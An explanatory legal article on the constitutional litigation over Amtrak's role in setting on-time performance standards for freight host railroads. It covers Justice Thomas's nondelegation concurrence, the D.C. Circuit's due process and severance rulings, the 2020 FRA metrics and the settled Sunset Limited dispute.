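Thomas complained that the parties had argued over how much control the government had over Amtrak without asking what kind of power Amtrak was using. The Constitution does not create a general "governmental power". Its Vesting Clauses give legislative power to Congress, executive power to the President and judicial power to the courts. Some tasks can be done by more than one branch, such as resolving a claim for money against the government, which a court, an agency or Congress can do. But Thomas argued that only Congress may make "generally applicable rules of private conduct", which tell people and companies what they must do.

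Thomas drew on English history to argue that the framers of the Constitution inherited a division between making law and enforcing it. In 1539 Parliament gave Henry VIII's proclamations the force of statutes, but it repealed that law within a decade. In 1611 the judge Edward Coke wrote that the king could not create a new offense by proclamation without Parliament.

The intelligible principle test that courts apply is far less strict. Thomas traced it to *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which an importer of barium dioxide challenged a tariff. Congress had let the President adjust import duties to offset differences in production costs between the United States and the main competing country. As Thomas read the case, the Court upheld the law because the President only had to find a fact, and Congress had already decided what would follow.

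Thomas thought later courts had kept the phrase "intelligible principle" but dropped that limit. They had upheld laws that told agencies to regulate "in the public interest" and let the Environmental Protection Agency set national standards for air quality. In his view, the test now required only "a minimal degree of specificity" in Congress's instructions to an agency.

Thomas acknowledged that some of the history did not support his view. Calculating production costs can involve a policy judgment about the proper level of wages and profits. A 1794 law let the President impose an embargo on shipping whenever he thought public safety required it. Thomas replied that foreign relations may be different and that no court had tested the law.

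He relied on that exception in February 2026, when he dissented in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case about the President's tariffs. Quoting his Amtrak opinion, he argued that the limits on delegation do not apply to rules about foreign trade, including import duties. No other justice took this view, and the President lost, as Root (2026) reported. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, objected that the Constitution's text does not contain the line Thomas drew between Congress's core and non-core powers. The objection also weakens his argument about Amtrak, which depends on the same definition of core legislative power. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, traced that definition to the English jurist William Blackstone and the Due Process Clause rather than to Article I.

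### Why he called the holding a non sequitur

Thomas argued that the private nondelegation doctrine is just one application of the Vesting Clauses. A private company cannot make federal rules because it is not Congress, the President or a court. But being part of the government does not entitle a body to exercise every federal power. The Postal Service, for instance, may not hear criminal appeals.

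Thomas therefore called the majority's holding "all but a non sequitur". He reasoned that Amtrak could not use any of the three powers if it were private, but that being governmental was not enough to let it use the power section 207 gave it. He acknowledged that the majority had not claimed otherwise. The phrase is a little unfair to Kennedy, who had to correct a ruling that depended entirely on Amtrak's being private.

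Instead, Justice Thomas proposed that courts first classify the power Amtrak was using, and then check whether Amtrak met the Constitution's requirements for using it.

Thomas classified the power as legislative because the standards determined what a railroad's legal duty involved. A railroad might show that including the standards in its agreement with Amtrak was impracticable, but it still had a legal duty to try. In his view, Section 207 therefore failed at the second step, because Amtrak is not Congress and the standards had not passed both houses and gone to the President.

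*Currin*, the tobacco case, was a precedent against Thomas's view. The Supreme Court had reasoned that deciding whether a rule takes effect is not an exercise of legislative power, so Congress could leave that choice to the growers. Thomas thought *INS v. Chadha* (1983) had discredited this reasoning. In *Chadha*, the Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress veto an executive decision to allow a deportable immigrant to stay. It held that such a veto was a legislative act, which must pass both houses and go to the President. Thomas reasoned that if a veto is legislative when the House of Representatives uses it, it is also legislative when tobacco growers use it. Justice Byron White had pointed out the similarity in his *Chadha* dissent.

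A defender of *Currin* could reply that *Chadha* was about Congress avoiding its own procedures, which private growers cannot do. The D.C. Circuit still treated *Currin* as good law in 2016 and 2018.

Thomas accepted that lower courts had to follow the intelligible principle test and would probably classify Amtrak's power as executive. If they did, he wanted them to ask whether the President had enough control over Amtrak, starting with the power to appoint and dismiss its leaders and then considering the requirements Alito had listed. After the 2015 decision, the AAR made a similar argument, questioning whether a corporation could regulate if the President appointed only part of its board. Brown left that question undecided in 2016, and Millett later found it moot.

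The main reply to Thomas is that modern government depends on delegated rulemaking. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court wrote that Congress "simply cannot do its job" in a complex society unless it can delegate power under broad instructions. Thomas accepted that his rule would slow the government down, but he thought this was an advantage. He cited the philosopher John Locke, who believed that legislatures should make new rules only occasionally, and quoted Alexander Hamilton's view that it is worth losing a few good laws to prevent a number of bad ones. The Court has not adopted Thomas's view, and it applied the intelligible principle test again in *Consumers' Research* in 2025.

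Section 207 offers some support to both sides. Congress wrote the 80% threshold for investigations into the statute, so it can legislate a performance standard. But on Thomas's view, Congress would also have had to enact every detail of the 2010 standards, from the on-time rate for each type of route to the limit on delays, and pass another law to change any of them.

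## Whether Amtrak may regulate railroads it competes with

The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak is part of the government for constitutional purposes, but Amtrak still had instructions to maximize its revenue and still needed the freight railroads' track. The AAR argued that due process bars even a public body with those interests from regulating its rivals. The D.C. Circuit agreed on April 29, 2016. Judge Brown wrote the opinion for the same three judges who had ruled in 2013.

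Boasberg had declined to consider this argument in 2012, but Brown found it in paragraph 54 of the complaint, which alleged that section 207 let Amtrak use rulemaking power to improve its commercial position.

She then set out her reasoning as a syllogism:

- Giving a self-interested body regulatory authority over its competitors violates due process.
- Section 207 gives a self-interested body, Amtrak, regulatory authority over its competitors.
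- Section 207 therefore violates due process.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the government had to defeat one of them.

### The rule against regulating a competitor

Brown found only one Supreme Court case, *Carter Coal*, on whether a self-interested body may make rules for its competitors. In that 1936 case, the Court ruled against letting most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. It objected that the power went to private persons with interests adverse to others in the same business, and not to an official body, "presumptively disinterested". Its concern could have been the producers' private status or their stake in the result. If only private status mattered, the case could not help the AAR once Amtrak counted as governmental.

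Brown concluded that the Court had objected mainly to self-interest. The Court said that nobody may hold "the power to regulate the business of another, and especially of a competitor", and it based its ruling partly on the Due Process Clause.

Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, had urged this reading on the court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Alexander Volokh in Support of Plaintiff-Appellant* (2015). He noted that *Carter Coal* cited two older due process cases. In one, a city had let property owners set a line beyond which nobody could build. In the other, a city had let neighbors decide whether someone could open a home for children or old people. He argued that due process was the natural basis for *Carter Coal* because due process concerns fairness, whereas limits on delegation concern how much power Congress has given away.

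Volokh also denied that any special rule bars delegation to private bodies. Brown kept the rule against private delegation that she had drawn from *Carter Coal* in 2013, and she also relied on the same case for a due process rule.

The government relied on a 1979 D.C. Circuit precedent, *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC*, which tolerated much more bias. A member of the Federal Trade Commission had publicly called for limits on television advertising aimed at children, and the agency soon proposed some. Advertisers wanted the commissioner disqualified. The court refused, reasoning that policymakers, like legislators, have to debate policy and form opinions, and that the remedy for an unpopular opinion is political. To disqualify a rulemaker, a challenger needed clear and convincing evidence of "an unalterably closed mind".

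Brown distinguished the 1979 precedent because it involved a commissioner who had prejudged a policy, while Amtrak had money at stake. But the reasoning behind that decision also supported the government, since the President and Congress controlled Amtrak and voters could hold them responsible. Members of Congress may also vote for laws that benefit themselves. Brown replied that the framers had not trusted elections alone to restrain self-interest. They had added other checks, such as requiring both houses of Congress to agree, and these did not fit agencies well.

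The distinction between opinions and money is sound, but it leaves Brown's rule with little support beyond *Carter Coal*. The AAR had cited cases in which financial interests disqualified officials, including one about a mayor who kept the fines he imposed as a judge. Brown declined to rely on them because due process is stricter when officials decide individual cases than when they make general rules. Neither *Carter Coal* nor the 1979 decision, which she called "two imperfect precedents", involved a government rulemaker with a financial stake.

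### Whether Amtrak was self-interested

The law requires Amtrak to operate as a for-profit corporation and try to "maximize its revenues and minimize Government subsidies". Congress also let Amtrak pay its officers more than comparable railroad executives in any year when it received no federal assistance. Brown treated this as a real incentive, but Amtrak received more than $1 billion a year in subsidies, so its officers were unlikely to get the higher pay.

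The government answered that Amtrak also had public duties, such as offering reduced fares to disabled people. Brown replied that ordinary companies obey the Clean Air Act and still pursue profit. The comparison is imperfect, because Congress created Amtrak to provide a public service. She argued more persuasively that the government had not shown that any of these duties restrained Amtrak when it helped decide how much delay a host railroad could cause.

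Freight railroads carry no passengers, but Brown said they compete with Amtrak for track. If a freight train waits in a siding so that an Amtrak train can pass, Amtrak gains time and the freight railroad loses it. This differs from the rivalry in *Carter Coal*, where both sides sold the same product. Congress had also already given Amtrak trains priority in 1973, though the standards still affected how strictly the STB would enforce it.

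### Whether the standards regulated anyone

The government denied that Amtrak was acting as a regulator. It said the standards measured Amtrak's own performance and could affect a freight railroad only if the railroad agreed to put them in a contract or broke its existing duty to give Amtrak trains preference.

Brown answered that the contracts were not fully voluntary. Host railroads had to incorporate the standards "to the extent practicable", and if they couldn't agree with Amtrak, the STB would set the terms. Missing a standard could also trigger an STB investigation, even if the host had not accepted that standard in a contract. More investigations made it more likely that the STB would find that a host had failed to give Amtrak preference. Brown quoted Alito's 2015 conclusion that railroads had "powerful incentives to obey" and that this amounted to regulatory power. She admitted that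 it was unclear whether the standards could affect the size of an award.

The court was right that the standards created legal risk, but it did not ask how much. The statute separately created that risk for any train below 80% on-time performance, so the 2010 standards added risk mainly for trains above 80% that missed a stricter target. The standards' 900-minute delay limit probably added less, since routes that exceeded it tended to be below 80% already.

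### The government's other replies

The government argued that Amtrak differed from the coal producers because it was under federal control. Brown replied that government oversight would not have fixed the coal scheme, because the problem was the power to regulate a competitor.

The government also presented the FRA as an independent check on Amtrak. Brown was doubtful because the two belonged to the same branch and section 207 did not require the FRA to protect freight railroads or limit Amtrak's pursuit of profit. The FRA also could not overrule Amtrak, and if they deadlocked, an arbitrator might side with Amtrak.

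The government had a precedent on biased regulators in *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979). Texas required most members of its optometry board to belong to a professional association that excluded some commercial optometrists. The Supreme Court held that those optometrists had no right to a sympathetic board. Brown distinguished the case because the optometrists had objected to who sat on the board but had not alleged that its members would act out of self-interest.

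Finally, the government pointed out that Congress could have written the same standards itself or told the FRA to write them alone. Brown rejected this argument because neither Congress nor the FRA would have been a market participant. She concluded that Congress may create a corporation to compete or to regulate, but not to do both.

### Footnote 4 and the 2017 order

On September 9, 2016, the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Litigation News* (2019). The government then decided not to go to the Supreme Court for the time being. In a February 1, 2017, letter to the Speaker of the House, the U.S. Department of Justice (2017) said it would ask the district court to strike only the arbitration clause, which would let the FRA and Amtrak write new standards together.

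The plan relied on footnote 4 of Brown's opinion, where she acknowledged that *Currin* and *Adkins*, the tobacco and coal-price cases, upheld rules made jointly by an agency and a self-interested group. She said those cases did not apply because the arbitrator undermined the FRA's ability to "hold the line against overreaching by Amtrak". The government inferred that without an arbitrator there would be no due process violation.

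Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in *Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation* on March 23, 2017. He reasoned that section 207 could be unconstitutional even without its arbitration clause. The D.C. Circuit could have limited its ruling to that clause but did not, and he concluded that a district judge had no authority to narrow it. He declared all of section 207 void and, with both sides' agreement, vacated the 2010 standards.

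### Millett and Tatel on what the 2016 ruling meant

The government appealed, and a panel of three different D.C. Circuit judges reversed Boasberg by two votes to one on July 20, 2018. The 2016 holding bound the new panel, and nobody asked it to reconsider that holding, but the judges disagreed about what the holding was.

Judge Millett, writing for herself and Chief Judge Merrick Garland, held that the arbitration clause had caused the due process violation. The clause let Amtrak take a deadlock with the FRA to arbitration and, if it persuaded the arbitrator, obtain binding standards over the FRA's objection. Without the clause, Amtrak would have to persuade the FRA itself. Millett wrote that interested parties do not become regulators by trying to persuade agencies, which they do all the time.

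Judge David Tatel thought the 2016 panel had objected to Amtrak's joint authorship of the standards, not just to the arbitration clause. The panel had explained over seven pages why section 207 violated due process, and it mentioned arbitration only when answering the government's replies. It had even described the arbitrator as a constraint on Amtrak, which would be unlikely if it saw the arbitrator as the source of Amtrak's power. Nobody had used the arbitration clause in 2010, so if it was the only defect, Amtrak and the FRA could repeat the same process and issue the same standards. Tatel doubted that the earlier judges had meant to allow this after calling the scheme "intolerable".

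He also pointed out that the 2016 panel had seen no need to rule on the makeup of Amtrak's board. That makes sense if the AAR had already won the removal of all of section 207, but not if it had won the removal of only one clause.

In the 2016 opinion, Brown's statement that oversight would not have cured the coal scheme favors Tatel, but footnote 4, which she attached to that sentence, favors Millett. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish general supervision of a self-interested body from an agency's power to approve each rule the body proposes. Supervision would not save the scheme, but approval might, as it had in *Currin* and *Adkins*. This reading supports Millett and keeps the 2016 ruling consistent with Supreme Court precedent.

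Tatel also answered the footnote, reasoning that Brown could cite the arbitrator to distinguish those cases without implying that they would control if there were no arbitrator. In 2013 the same panel had distinguished them because Amtrak could both help write the standards and block changes to them, and Amtrak kept both powers after the arbitrator was removed. The FRA could now refuse a 900-minute limit, but it still could not adopt a 1,200-minute limit if Amtrak objected. Millett stressed the FRA's veto but said little about Amtrak's.

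They also disagreed about whether the FRA was neutral. Tatel cited Brown's doubts about an agency that worked "in tandem" with Amtrak. Millett replied that the FRA did not have to represent the freight railroads as long as it could stop Amtrak, and that Brown had called the FRA presumptively disinterested if it acted alone. Tatel's reading explains more of the 2016 opinion, including its closing passage on the choice between competing and regulating. Millett's depends heavily on a footnote, but its rule is easier to reconcile with the older cases.

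Millett found the defect only in the arbitration clause, so she had to decide whether the rest of section 207 could stand without it. Courts presume that it can, unless Congress would have preferred no law to the shortened one. She found no sign that the clause had been essential to the bargain in Congress, and noted that Amtrak and the FRA had worked together for almost half a century, mostly without binding arbitration. The AAR objected that the government had raised severance too late, but Millett answered that the question arises only after a court has found a law unconstitutional. Tatel thought the government should have raised the narrower ground when it asked the full court to rehear the 2016 case, and said he might then have voted for rehearing.

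In January 2019, the AAR asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Amtrak could regulate its own industry and whether severance could save section 207. The Court declined to hear the case, *Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation* (2019), on June 3 without giving reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took no part. The refusal left Millett's ruling in force but did not endorse it. In *AAR Statement on Supreme Court’s Decision on Metrics Standards* (2019), the AAR's president, Ian Jefferies, said he was disappointed by the decision but pleased that the 2010 standards remained invalid.

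### The 2020 standards

Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began work on the standards again in July 2019. They consulted the freight railroads, states, unions and passenger groups, and the FRA received more than 320 comments on its draft. The FRA said it had sought and considered Amtrak's input and then, "as the agency with rulemaking authority", had itself decided what the rule would contain. By that account, the process resembled the one in *Adkins*, where the industry proposed and the agency decided, although section 207 still calls for Amtrak and the FRA to develop the standards jointly.

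The new rule took effect on December 16, 2020. It measures the share of passengers who reach their own stop no more than 15 minutes late. Suppose 150 of a train's 200 passengers get off on time at a city along the way, and the other 50 reach the last station 40 minutes late. The train scores 75%, whereas a measure based only on the last station would count the whole train as late. Passengers whose train is canceled with less than four hours' notice count as late.

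The minimum score is 80% over two consecutive quarters. The FRA still tracks delay per 10,000 train-miles but sets no limit on it. As the Surface Transportation Board's *Complaint and Petition of the National Railroad Passenger Corp* (2023) noted, the rule sets only this one minimum standard, which duplicates the threshold Congress wrote into the statute. The standard therefore adds little to a host railroad's risk of investigation, whereas Brown called the 2010 standards regulation mainly because they increased that risk. The definition of "on time" still matters because it determines which trains fall below 80%.

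The FRA delayed the standard for six months so that Amtrak and its host railroads could adjust their schedules to the new measure. They disagreed over some of the schedules, including the Sunset Limited's.

### The Sunset Limited investigation

The Sunset Limited runs three times a week in each direction between New Orleans and Los Angeles, mostly on track hosted by Union Pacific. Amtrak filed a complaint with the STB on December 8, 2022, and later updated its figures for the share of passengers arriving on time:

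| Fiscal quarter | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2022 | 40% | 40% |
| Second, 2022 | 24% | 35% |
| Third, 2022 | 10% | 11% |
| Fourth, 2022 | 11% | 7% |
| First, 2023 | 31% | 26% |
| Second, 2023 | 45% | 38% |

Amtrak attributed more than 74% of the delay on Union Pacific's segments in fiscal 2022 to the freight company. It said some freight trains were too long to pull over and let a passenger train by, and that on one stretch of more than 450 miles, no siding could hold a train longer than 10,000 feet. Union Pacific blamed an unrealistic timetable and said Amtrak had refused to change it. Union Pacific also argued that the preference law was too vague to support damages, which would have given the freight railroads a new constitutional challenge.

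The Surface Transportation Board (STB) opened its investigation of Union Pacific on July 11, 2023, as the law required once Amtrak had complained about a train with on-time performance below 80%. An earlier Amtrak complaint, against Canadian National, had ended in 2018 before the parties exchanged evidence. The STB planned to decide first whether Union Pacific had denied Amtrak preference, and to consider damages only if it had. Its staff examined more than 1,000 separate delays. In January 2025, the STB still hoped to reach a decision by early summer.

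Amtrak and Union Pacific settled in July 2025. Railway Age's *Amtrak, Union Pacific Settle Sunset Limited Dispute* (2026) quoted Amtrak's filing, which said Union Pacific had made commitments on punctuality and accepted consequences if it missed them. Union Pacific would also train its staff in their legal duties to Amtrak, and the companies had agreed on a process for settling the timetable. The Surface Transportation Board's *STB Grants Amtrak Request to Dismiss Sunset Limited On-Time Performance Proceeding* (2025) announced that the board had closed the case on August 6 and dismissed the complaint with prejudice, so Amtrak cannot bring it again. The board made no finding on who had caused the delays and did not rule on Union Pacific's vagueness argument.

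The settlement came two days after Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, another freight railroad, announced a merger that needed the STB's approval. In *STB Dismisses Amtrak's Late-Trains Case Against Union Pacific*, Mathews (2025) thought the dismissal helped clear the way for the deal, and a Railway Age columnist was openly suspicious of the timing. The merger may well have made Union Pacific more willing to settle, but both sides also expected a decision soon in a case with no precedent.

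On April 1, 2026, Amtrak and Union Pacific announced another agreement that moved the Sunset Limited onto five miles of Union Pacific track near Avondale, Louisiana. Host railroads as a group still exceeded the old 900-minute limit in March 2026.
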